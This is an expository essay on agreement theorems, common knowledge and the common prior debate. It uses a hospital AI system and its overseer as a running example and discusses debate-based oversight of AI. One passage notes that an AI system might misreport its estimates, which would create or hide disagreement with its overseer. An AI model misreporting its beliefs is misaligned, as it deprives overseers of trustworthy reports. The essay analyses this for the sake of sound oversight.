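# What agreement theorems do and do not imply for disagreement among AI systems and their overseers

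## The question and the concepts it needs

Agreement theorems are mathematical results about when rational people can keep disagreeing after each has learned what the other thinks. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the first one in 1976. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system manage its computers, and the system proposes to switch off an old server and reports that the plan is certainly safe. The system's overseer, the person responsible for judging, approving or correcting what it does, puts the chance that the plan is safe at one in two. Each has heard the other's estimate. Agreement theorems bear on whether one of them should adopt the other's estimate or both may keep their own.

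There is a respectable argument that the system and its overseer should not both keep their opinions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot end with different ones if their opinions are common knowledge between them, a technical term explained below. The idea is that an opinion carries information. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, call someone else's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". So the system's certainty should count as evidence for the overseer, and the overseer's doubt as evidence for the system. If both give that evidence its due weight, they ought to converge without showing each other the evidence behind their opinions. If they don't converge, that would be a warning that something is wrong with one of them.

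The hope takes different forms for different pairs. Two AI systems might talk until they agree on an answer, which a developer might then be tempted to trust. An AI system and its overseer might do the same, as in the hospital's case. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats the whole problem of aligning AI with people as one of reaching agreement, in which a human called Alice and a robot called Rob jointly estimate a set of quantities. The last pair is two idealized humans. Some proposals would have AI systems act on what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected for longer. These proposals are much easier to carry out if such idealized humans would want roughly the same things.

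### States, probabilities and evidence

We can model the hospital case with two facts: whether anything still uses the server, and whether its backup works. The plan does harm only if something still uses the server and the backup fails.

| State | Server still in use? | Backup works? | Plan safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |

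A *state* is a description of everything that bears on the question. In state 2, for example, the server is idle and the backup is broken. An *event* is a set of states, so "the plan is safe" is the set of states 1, 2 and 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) likewise treats propositions as sets of possible worlds.

An agent's *prior* is the probabilities it assigns before taking its own evidence into account. If the system and the overseer both give each state a probability of 1/4, they have a common prior, and on that prior the plan is safe with probability 3/4. An agent's *posterior* is the probabilities it holds after updating the prior on its evidence. *Bayes' rule* connects the two. For an event A and evidence E,

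P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E).

The numerator is the prior probability that A and E are both true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states that an agent who becomes certain of E, and learns nothing else, should adopt P(A | E) as its new probability for A.

Suppose the overseer has tested the backup and it failed. That leaves states 2 and 4, which have a combined prior probability of 1/2. Only state 2, with prior 1/4, is safe, so the overseer's posterior for "safe" is (1/4)/(1/2), or 1/2. Meanwhile, the system has read the access logs and found that nothing uses the server. That leaves states 1 and 2, which are both safe, so the system's posterior is 1, which differs from the overseer's although neither has made a mistake.

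An agent's *information partition* divides the possible states into groups, such that the agent cannot tell apart states in the same group. The system sees the logs but not the backup, so its groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The overseer's groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

The overseer and the system now exchange only their probabilities, which is enough to share all the relevant evidence. The overseer reasons that if the logs had shown any use, the system would have considered states 3 and 4 possible and reported 1/2. It reported 1, so the server is idle. Since the overseer already knows that the backup failed, it concludes that the state is 2 and becomes certain too. The system can infer from the overseer's 1/2 that the backup is broken, because an overseer with a working backup would have been certain.

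The inference works only because each party knows what the other could have observed. Aumann builds this assumption into his model and argues that it loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how information reaches each person. That is enough for the mathematics, but in a real hospital the overseer may not know which logs the system read, and then "certain" is much harder to interpret.

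### Common knowledge and two muddy faces

"Each has heard the other" can mean several things. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which every student has privately learned that the instructor will be late. This becomes common knowledge once a student says so aloud in front of the rest.

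Saying aloud what everybody already knows can change what they know, and the standard demonstration is a puzzle about muddy faces. Van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, tentatively traces the puzzle to an 1823 footnote about a French parlour game in which people blacken each other's faces. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use it to distinguish the levels of knowledge a group can have.

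Alice and Bob have been playing outside and both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time. Both will say no every time. Bob's "no" teaches Alice nothing about her own forehead, because he would say it whether hers was muddy or clean. If hers were clean, he would see no mud and have no reason to suspect his own, and if hers is muddy, he is in the same position as she is.

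Suppose the father begins by announcing, in front of both, that at least one of them is muddy. They both already knew that, and they still answer no to his first question. But this time Alice can reason: "If my face were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he was the muddy one and said yes. He said no. So my face is muddy." Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes to the second question.

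The announcement added a further layer of knowledge. Alice and Bob each already knew that someone was muddy, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because if her own face was clean, he could see no mud. Halpern and Moses point out that it would not have helped if the father had told each child the same thing in private. Bigger groups need more layers. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) describes a hundred children who each see ninety-nine muddy foreheads. None of them can work out whether their own forehead is muddy until the teacher says that at least one is. They then all stand up at the hundredth request.

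Information partitions make the endless list of "knows that" manageable. In the true state both faces are muddy, but Alice cannot rule out the state in which only Bob is muddy. In that state, Bob could not rule out the one in which nobody is. These two steps form a chain from the true state to one with no mud, although in the true state both of them can rule that state out. In Aumann's definition, an event is common knowledge when it holds in every state that such a chain can reach, however long the chain. After the announcement that at least one face is muddy, no chain can reach the state with no mud, so the announced fact becomes common knowledge.

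In the hospital example, an overseer who quietly reads the system's estimate in a file knows the estimate, but it is not yet common knowledge. Aumann says his result fails when people merely know each other's posteriors, but applies if they tell each other their posteriors and trust each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* similarly treats truthfulness as a crucial assumption in a version of the puzzle where a cook makes the announcement to messy diners. Without it, the diners might share a common belief but not common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show that strict common knowledge is also unattainable where communication can fail, though weaker versions can often be attained.

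### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the overseer has heard the system's estimate and thought about it, and still says one in two. This could have at least four different explanations.

The two parties may have different evidence, as in the example above, where one had read logs and the other had tested a backup. Their disagreement persists if the estimates have not become common knowledge, or if one side cannot tell what the other's estimate is based on.

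The system and the overseer may have different priors. Suppose both see the same log, which shows no activity for three months. A server that is still needed might have a 1/4 chance of being that quiet, because some jobs run only at the end of the year, while an abandoned server would certainly be that quiet. If the system started with a 10% probability that the server was needed and the overseer started with 60%, updating correctly by Bayes' rule takes them to about 3% and 27%. One might object that the overseer's 60% came from years of working in hospitals, and so already reflects evidence. The dispute over common priors is about whether any difference would remain once all such experience had been counted.

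Somebody may have reasoned badly. The system might have misread the dates in the log, or the overseer might be giving too much weight to one memorable outage. Aumann did not think that the strong disagreements about probabilities among people who respect each other's judgment were conclusive evidence that their priors differ, since such people may suspect each other of systematic biases of the kind psychologists had begun to document.

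The system and the overseer may also disagree because they want different things. Both might put the chance of an hour's interruption at 2%, yet the system recommends going ahead because the saving is large, and the overseer refuses because somebody might be in surgery during that hour. They do not disagree about any probability. In ordinary speech, "safe" covers both how likely a harm is and how much risk of it is acceptable, so people can easily mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts. The table above avoids this only by stipulating what "safe" means.

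Aumann's theorem addresses only differences of evidence. It assumes that everyone shares a common prior and calculates correctly. It does not cover differences in values, because an event is only a set of states and does not rank them. The theorem can still help diagnose a disagreement. If two parties' opinions are common knowledge and still differ, then differing evidence cannot be the whole explanation, and either their priors differ or someone has made an error. A more basic worry is that people and AI systems may not hold the opinions they state. Aaronson lists common knowledge of honesty among the background assumptions, alongside common knowledge of rationality. A system that misreports its estimate can create an apparent disagreement where there is none, or hide a real one.

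### Judged debate and group discussion

AI researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures, and agreement theorems bear on them very differently.

In *judged debate*, two AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check directly. Both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, about where to go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If the first debater instead responded to Bali by switching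 to Hawaii, it ought to lose, because it would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural compared with human conversation, where both sides learn as they go.

The judge remains central in later work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge sees a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's argument. The argument is meant to help the judge decide whether the answer is right.

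In *group discussion*, several AI systems show each other their answers and revise them. Papers often call this multi-agent debate, although the systems need not take opposing sides. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had copies of a language model answer a question separately. They then showed each copy the others' answers and asked for an updated one, repeating this for several rounds. There is no judge, and the aim is a single common answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) also separates exchanges meant to improve a joint answer from those meant for oversight.

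Group discussion outwardly resembles Aumann's setting, since the participants state opinions, take in each other's and revise. But the instructions ask for revision, so a model might move towards the others because it was told to reconsider and not because it has weighed what their answers reveal. Judged debate doesn't resemble Aumann's setting even outwardly, because the debaters argue to win and only the judge is supposed to revise an opinion. If the debaters are still opposed at the end, that doesn't show what either would estimate if asked.

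*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs by keeping the judge but letting the debaters change their minds. Two models start from different answers. In each round they look for the crux, the disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge reads the transcript and gives the final answer whether or not the two models agree by the end.

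## What the agreement theorem says and how it is proved

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event A are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. He published the theorem "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the terms are defined.

The proof uses the chains of states that define common knowledge. Call the two people Alice and Bob, and let R be the set of states that a chain can reach from the true one. If R contains one state in a group of Alice's, it contains the whole group, because one more step takes the chain to any other state in that group. The same holds for Bob's groups, so each person's groups divide R up exactly.

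Suppose Alice's posterior for A is the number a, and this is common knowledge. Then it is a in every state of R. So for each of her groups G inside R,

P(A and G) = a × P(G).

Adding up these equations for all her groups in R gives P(A and R) = a × P(R), or

a = P(A | R).

If Bob's posterior b is common knowledge too, the same addition over his groups gives b = P(A | R), so a = b. The common prior matters here because the two results are equal only if Alice and Bob use the same P.

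Alice and Bob can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states. Alice's groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the event is {1, 4} and the true state is 1. Alice's posterior is 1/2, and Bob knows this because it would be 1/2 in either of her groups. Bob's is 1/3, and Alice knows this because both states she considers possible are in his larger group. But Bob's posterior is not common knowledge, because he thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Alice could not tell whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

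### Reaching agreement by talking

Alice and Bob can try to make their posteriors common knowledge by stating them, but hearing the other's posterior may change their own. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved a result about this in 1982 and restate it in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). If there are finitely many states, and two people with a common prior take turns stating their posteriors, each updating on what the other has said, then they eventually stop changing their minds, and by then they agree.

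Take nine equally likely states. Alice's groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1.

| Statement | States it rules out | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | She would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | He would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 | She would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
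| Bob: 1/3 | none | | 1 to 3 |

Neither of the first two statements is news to the person who hears it. Alice already knew that Bob would say 1/2, and Bob knew that Alice would say 1/3, whichever of her first two groups she was in. But the statements change what Alice would say in state 4. At the start she could not have told state 4 from 5 and 6, and would have said 1/3. Once Bob's 1/2 has eliminated 5 and 6, she would recognise state 4 and be certain of the event. So when she repeats 1/3, Bob learns that the state is not 4, and he moves all the way to her number. She never moves towards his. (The event is in fact false, so agreeing on 1/3 has not made them right.)

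The conversation has to end because there are finitely many states, so only finitely many statements can rule one out. Once neither person's statement would rule out another state, each person's posterior is constant across the remaining states. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem applies. How many statements this takes is a separate question.

An outsider who sees only the stated probabilities can infer very little. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite sequence of opinions could be the beginning of a conversation between two perfect reasoners with a common prior, except that when one claims certainty, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, both parties say 1/4 twice, which looks like agreement, and then both say 3/4.

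The construction of such conversations works backwards, adding a new opening statement in front of an existing conversation. Each of the first speaker's groups of states gains two states, one where the event happens and one where it does not. Their probabilities are chosen so that the speaker would open with the same number in every group, so the opening reveals nothing. In any of the added states, the listener would be certain whether the event happens. Once the listener replies with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, all the added states are ruled out, and the old conversation runs as before.

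So if two AI systems keep restating opposite estimates, an overseer cannot conclude from the estimates alone that either system is reasoning badly. Matching estimates also do not show that the systems have finished learning from each other.

### Why they should not bet

A similar argument applies to bets. Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each expects to make money from a bet between them. Alice's expected gain is positive in each of her groups in R, so her average gain over R is positive, and so is Bob's. But whatever one wins the other loses, so the two averages must add up to zero, which is impossible if both are positive.

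Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) proved a much more general version, now known as the no-trade theorem. The traders are risk-averse and start from a position that no trade could improve for one of them without hurting another, perhaps because they have already traded. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that some trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, then everyone must be indifferent to it, and if they are strictly risk-averse the trade is zero. Otherwise they could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever these circumstances arose, which would have improved on the starting position. The traders don't need a full common prior. They may disagree about how likely the outcomes are, provided they agree on how likely each piece of evidence is given each outcome.

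Milgrom and Stokey's example shows how far the reasoning has to go before the bet disappears. One of two outcomes, X or Y, has occurred, and there is a clue numbered from 1 to 5. These are the prior probabilities of each combination:

| Clue | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Bob will pay Alice a dollar if the outcome is X, and she will pay him a dollar if it is Y. Alice's groups of clues are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}; Bob's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. The clue is 3, so Alice knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3. Alice therefore gives X a probability of 2/3, Bob gives Y a probability of 2/3, and each expects to gain from the bet. Alice still wants to bet after considering whether Bob would accept. On his own evidence he would accept whether the clue was 3 or 4, so his willingness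 gives her no new information.

But Bob would refuse if the clue were 1, because X would then be very likely. So if Alice knows only that the clue is 1 or 2, she should infer from Bob's acceptance that it is 2. That is bad for her, so she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Alice would refuse at clue 5, so Bob should refuse whenever he knows only that the clue is 4 or 5. Both would still accept only at clue 3, where X and Y are equally likely. If Alice and Bob are even slightly risk-averse, they will not bet.

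### What the theorem assumes

Aumann's one-sentence statement mentions a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors. His model contains a good deal more. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, picks out four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses and his statement leaves out: common knowledge of which prior the parties share, of how they update, of the truth of their evidence, and of their knowing what they know. With these included, the premises are:

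1. Alice and Bob have opinions about the same event.
2. They have the same prior. (Whether people ever do is disputed.)
3. It is common knowledge which prior this is.
4. Both update by Bayes' rule, and this is common knowledge.
5. Their information partitions are common knowledge, so each knows what the other could have observed in every state.
6. Neither of them takes anything false as evidence, and this is common knowledge.
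7. If either of them knows something, they know that they know it, and this is common knowledge too.
8. Every piece of evidence they might receive has a prior probability above zero.
9. They know all the logical consequences of what they know, so calculation costs them nothing.
10. Their posteriors for the event are common knowledge. If this comes about through talking, they must be honest and trust each other to be.

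A coin-tossing example from Aumann's paper shows why the partitions matter. Alice and Bob have a uniform prior over a coin's unknown bias. Someone with that prior who has seen h heads in n tosses should assign probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. If each tosses once, and Alice gets heads and Bob tails, their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

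However, three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. If Alice does not know how many tosses Bob made, she cannot tell whether his 1/3 rests on one toss or several, or how far to revise her own posterior. Aumann's answer is that they also share a prior about how many tosses each of them gets, so they can keep exchanging revised posteriors until these are equal. That is correct within the model, but sharing such a prior is a strong assumption. An overseer and an AI system would need the same prior about the server, and also about which logs the system might have read and how many.

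### Many levels of knowledge are not enough

Common knowledge is an infinite list of conditions, and Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that no finite number of them is enough to guarantee agreement. Suppose a model has finitely many states, and the people in it have different priors but agree on which states are possible. For any number N, there is another model, with a common prior, in which everyone has the same knowledge and the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to level N, as in the first. So two people with a common prior can disagree, know that they disagree, know that they know it, and so on for any finite number of levels.

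The same gap appears when people have to act together. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989), two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action pays off only if conditions are good and both players choose it, and a player who chooses it alone loses more than either could have gained. Conditions are probably bad. Only the first player learns which they are, and she chooses the safe action if they are bad. If they are good, her computer automatically emails the second player. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost.

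The players should play safe even if they have built up a thousand levels of knowledge that conditions are good by the time a message is lost. If the second player has received nothing, conditions are probably bad, so he plays safe. If the first player has sent one email and received no reply, either her email or his reply was lost. Her email went first, so it is slightly more likely to be the one lost, with probability 1/(2 − ε). He is therefore probably playing safe, and she should too. If he has confirmed once and heard no more, he faces the same odds that she is playing safe, and the argument continues in this way for any number of messages.

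The players would do better without the confirmations. If the first player sent just one email, she could be almost certain that it had arrived, the second player would know that it had, and both could take the risky action.

The single email provides high confidence at every level, which is a much better substitute for common knowledge than certainty at many levels. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed this in 1989. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) sets out their definition: an event is common p-belief if both people give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to their both doing so, and so on without end. When the single email arrives, it is common (1 − ε)-belief that conditions are good, but with the endless confirmations this is not common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more.

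Monderer and Samet also proved an approximate version of Aumann's theorem. If two people have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). The proof in Morris's paper is a looser form of Aumann's. It replaces the single set R with two overlapping sets, one made up of Alice's groups and the other of Bob's, and each set has a probability of at least p given the other. Alice's posterior is an average over her set. At most a share 1 − p of that set lies outside the overlap, so her posterior is within 1 − p of the probability of A given the overlap. The same is true of Bob's posterior, which gives the limit of 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, improved the limit to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. If p is 0.95, the posteriors can differ by at most five percentage points.

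This also explains how Lipman's million levels are possible. If two people with a common prior disagree by 20 points, then however many levels of certainty they have, at some higher level one of them must be at most about 80% confident.

Agreement in opinion is less fragile than joint action in this respect. Morris shows that the 2(1 − p) limit still holds whenever the posteriors would be common p-belief if the two people ignored some of their information, such as a string of confirmations. An unreliable channel might therefore stop an overseer and an AI system from safely acting together while leaving their estimates close.

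### Lederman's counterexamples

Lederman assumes that the parties have a common prior and that their posteriors are common knowledge. Lederman then drops, one part at a time, the assumption that they have common knowledge of each other's priors and reasoning, and each time they can disagree.

The simplest example has six states and two people, Evens and Odds. Evens learns only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, and Odds learns only which of {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} contains it. Each assigns a probability to the event {2, 4, 6}. Evens has a uniform prior and always assigns the event 1/2. Odds has the same uniform prior in states 1 to 3, where he assigns the event 1/3. In states 4 to 6 his prior puts 4/9 on state 5 and 1/9 on each of the other five states, which again gives 1/3. Each person's answer is the same in every state, so both answers are common knowledge.

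Suppose the true state is 1. Odds and Evens then have the same prior and have both updated correctly, yet one says 1/2 and the other 1/3. Odds cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens could not rule out state 4, where his prior is different. So they don't commonly know that they share a prior. Aumann's proof fails because the sum over Odds's groups now mixes two priors. Lederman uses another example to show that people can disagree even when they commonly know that they share a prior, if they don't commonly know which one it is.

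A defender of Aumann could correctly reply that Evens and Odds do not have a common prior in Aumann's sense, because his model has the same prior in every state. Lederman answers that the usual argument for common priors, that rational people with the same evidence should believe the same things, supports only the claim that the parties share a prior, not that they have common knowledge that they share it.

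I would put more weight on how delicate the example is.

If Odds's second prior were also uniform, he would say 2/3 in states 4 to 6. Hearing 1/3 would then rule those states out, and further talk would bring both to 1/2. The disagreement persists only because two different priors happen to give the same answer.

Lederman's example about updating depends on a similar coincidence. Arnheim and Diotima commonly know that they share a uniform prior over six states, and in the true state both update correctly. But in some of the other states Diotima would miscalculate and give the same answer that she correctly gives in the true state. Arnheim cannot tell from her answer whether she calculated correctly, so he learns nothing from it, and their probabilities stay at 1/3 and 1/2.

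The example about false evidence does not depend on a coincidence. There are two states, and a person called Yes is certain of the second whichever is true. A person called Maybe considers both possible. If the second state is true, Yes is right and nobody believes anything false. Yes's certainty still gives Maybe no reason to change their probabilities, because Yes would be just as certain if the first state were true. This holds for any prior that gives both states some probability.

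The overseer in the hospital could easily be in Maybe's position, knowing that the backup has failed and hearing from the system that the plan is certainly safe. The overseer can become certain too only if the system would have reported something else had the logs shown that the server was in use. Let r be the probability that the system would still have reported certainty in that case. Since the overseer started with even odds on whether the server was in use, the posterior for "safe" is 1/(1 + r). If r is 0.01, the overseer should go to about 99%, and if r is 0.1, to about 91%. If r is 1, the overseer should stay at 50%, even if the system has read the logs correctly.

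## The dispute over common priors

An overseer deciding how far to trust a report that a plan is certainly safe starts from some odds that the server is in use. Aumann's theorem assumes that the AI system started from the same odds. The usual argument for this comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in the 1960s that we should attribute differences in people's probabilities entirely to differences in their information. On this view, as Aumann put it in 1976, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for differing. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, or the common prior assumption.

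The doctrine leaves room for much disagreement, because "information" includes a lifetime's experience. The overseer's initial probability that the server was needed was 60%, and the system's was 10%. A follower of Harsanyi would attribute that gap to what each had learned before. Aumann thought that much of the work on reconciling experts' estimates took the doctrine for granted. Experts have good reason to move towards each other's estimates if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ by nature.

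### Why probabilities might be less personal than tastes

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) asks why economists give each person their own utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically by how much the person values them, but hardly ever their own prior. He answers that utilities express tastes, and it would be silly to ask for an unbiased taste. People do try to make unbiased estimates of probability, however, and they criticise each other for wishful thinking. They also consult experts about probabilities, but not about tastes.

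That is a good argument that some probabilities are better than others, but it doesn't follow that one prior is best. Someone who asks a doctor for a prognosis mostly wants the benefit of the doctor's information, and would want it whether or not they shared a prior.

Aumann also makes the practical argument that models with different priors predict very little. His example is a game in which Bob loses whatever Alice wins. Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and the table shows Alice's winnings.

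| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

If Alice and Bob are rational and share a prior, she plays Top, he plays Left, and she wins 1. If their priors differ, both can be sure that they will end up in one of the four squares with a 9, while Alice gives a probability of 2/3 to the squares where she wins and Bob gives 2/3 to the squares where he wins. Each then expects to win 3, and neither wants to switch, although their winnings must add up to zero. Aumann accepts that this is logically consistent, but objects that such models hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to analyse.

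Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, surveys the debate and takes up Aumann's question about tastes and probabilities. According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Morris found that most defences of the assumption were pragmatic. Some economists feared that if they could choose priors freely, they could explain any behaviour. Others preferred to model an apparent difference in priors as a mistake in processing information, or as part of someone's utility function. Hédoin replies that economists have just as much latitude in choosing utility functions, and they accept that without complaint. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the claim that any outcome is possible once priors differ, and a theorem about nearly equal priors, described below, supports this.

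None of these pragmatic arguments gives an overseer a reason to believe that an AI system shares the overseer's prior. Economists can assume common priors to keep their models manageable, but an overseer needs the assumption to be true.

### Gul's objection and Aumann's reply

Aumann's 1987 paper concluded that equilibrium, game theory's standard prediction of how rational players will behave, follows from a Bayesian view of the world. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (Gul, 1998) argued that it does not. The objection matters equally for the agreement theorem, because both results need a common prior.

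Gul starts by observing that a model with states, priors and partitions can describe a history, in which people held their priors at some earlier date and then each learned something. It can instead describe only the present: what Alice and Bob now believe about the world, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on.

If the model describes a history, the priors were opinions that people really held at an earlier date. Gul argues that Bayesian rationality doesn't require those opinions to match. The version economists use, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, requires each person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but two consistent people can still differ. Gul also sees a problem in supposing that people at the earlier date had probabilities for their own later choices.

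Gul thinks the common prior assumption is harder to defend if the model describes only the present. Only one state is then real, and the rest are notation for what people believe about each other. Even if Alice is certain that it is raining, the model will contain states in which it is dry, because Bob is unsure. Alice and Bob may never have considered all of these states possible and given them probabilities. Gul concludes that a prior over the states is not anybody's opinion, so we cannot say what it would mean to accept that the priors were the same. An overseer and an AI system that first meet over the question of the server seem to be in this situation.

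Aumann replied in the same year. According to Hédoin, he said that the earlier stage could be hypothetical, since axiomatic arguments often rely on situations that never existed. He then derived a common prior from two axioms: people with the same information have the same probabilities, and people update by Bayes' rule when they learn something. If Alice and Bob lost all their private information, they would have the same probabilities by the first axiom. If each then got that information back and updated on it, they would arrive at their actual opinions, which must therefore come from one shared prior.

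Hédoin objects that the first axiom merely restates the common prior assumption. That seems right, so the proof could not persuade anyone who doubted the assumption. Gul's claim that rationality alone does not supply a common prior therefore stands. Aumann had come close to granting it in 1987, when he described the assumption as the one element of his model that was not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach. He had offered another defence, the "empty shell" argument, in a 1985 working paper, but he dropped it before publication because, as he told the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, he had found a flaw in it.

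Gul's charge of meaninglessness is easier to resist, because we can say what a common prior amounts to without imagining any earlier stage. Aumann's derivation does rely on such a stage. It is sensible to ask the overseer what they would have thought before testing the backup, but the derivation also needs answers to questions like what they would have thought without ever having seen a hospital, and those answers are much less clear.

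### A test that uses only present beliefs

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answer Gul with one of Gul's own examples. Alice knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and his probability of rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. He knows which, but Alice considers the two equally likely, whether it is raining or not. All of this is common knowledge.

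| State | Raining? | Bob's probability of rain | Ticket pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.4 | $0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | $22 |
| 3 | no | 0.4 | $20 |
| 4 | no | 0.5 | $2 |

No common prior could produce these beliefs. Alice's beliefs require states 1 and 2 to be equally likely, and also states 3 and 4. When Bob's probability is 0.5, states 2 and 4 must be equally likely, which would make all four states equally likely. But when his probability is 0.4, state 3 must be 1.5 times as likely as state 1.

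The beliefs themselves are also odd. If Bob's probability of rain varied because of evidence, the higher figure should be more common when it rains. Alice thinks it is equally common whether or not it rains, so she treats the variation in his opinion as noise.

Aumann's theorem does not reveal the problem, because there is no uncertain event for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge. The ticket in the last column reveals it. Alice values the ticket at $11 whether or not it is raining (the average of $0 and $22 if it is, and of $20 and $2 if it is not). Bob values it at $12 whichever probability he holds. So it is common knowledge that if Alice sells Bob the ticket for $11.50, each of them expects to gain 50 cents.

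In a model with finitely many states, all connected by the chains that define common knowledge, Alice and Bob lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet like this ticket, from which both expect to gain in every state. With more people, the bet becomes a set of payments that add up to zero. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* credits the result to Stephen Morris for finite models and, independently, to Yossi Feinberg for a wider class, and takes the shortest proof from Dov Samet.

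Half of the proof is the averaging argument against betting, which shows that with a common prior, the two expected gains cannot both be positive. The other half is geometrical. Any prior that could have led to Alice's present beliefs is an average of her possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of her groups of states. In the rain example, her possible priors are the mixtures of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), and Bob's are the mixtures of (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). We can picture each collection as a solid shape without dents. A common prior is a point that lies in both shapes. If the shapes do not touch, a flat surface can pass between them, and that surface defines a ticket with a payout for each state and a price. The ticket's expected payout is above the price under all of Bob's possible priors and below it under all of Alice's.

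For people who never shared an earlier stage, the common prior assumption therefore means that no such ticket exists. Whether rationality requires this is a separate question. Aumann suggests that Savage's theory could accommodate the assumption through an axiom that risk-averse people with the same information never bet against each other when their rationality is common knowledge. But the usual way to show that one person's probabilities are irrational is to find bets that the person would accept and that together lose money for certain. A bookmaker could buy the ticket from Alice for $11.25, sell it to Bob for $11.75 and keep 50 cents whatever the weather, but the loss is certain only for Alice and Bob taken together. Either of them might make money, so neither is irrational in that sense.

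Hédoin takes betting on sport as evidence that people with the same information disagree, but the evidence is weak because people who bet may enjoy gambling, believe they have inside knowledge or be bad at statistics. Hellman mentions a mathematical reason to doubt common priors. He and Samet showed that the combinations of beliefs that allow a common prior are rare in a precise topological sense. Exact matches are usually rare, though, and it may be more useful to ask how much changes when beliefs almost allow a common prior.

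### Almost common priors

Hellman measures how far Alice and Bob are from having a common prior. He takes the closest pair of priors, one from Alice's set of possible priors and one from Bob's, adds up the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state, and halves the total. The result is the *prior distance*, written ε, which ranges from 0 (a common prior) to 1.

In the rain example, the closest pair of priors is 5/22, 5/22, 6/22, 6/22 for Alice and 4/22, 6/22, 6/22, 6/22 for Bob. The absolute differences add up to 2/22, and the prior distance is half of that, 1/22, or about 4.5 percentage points.

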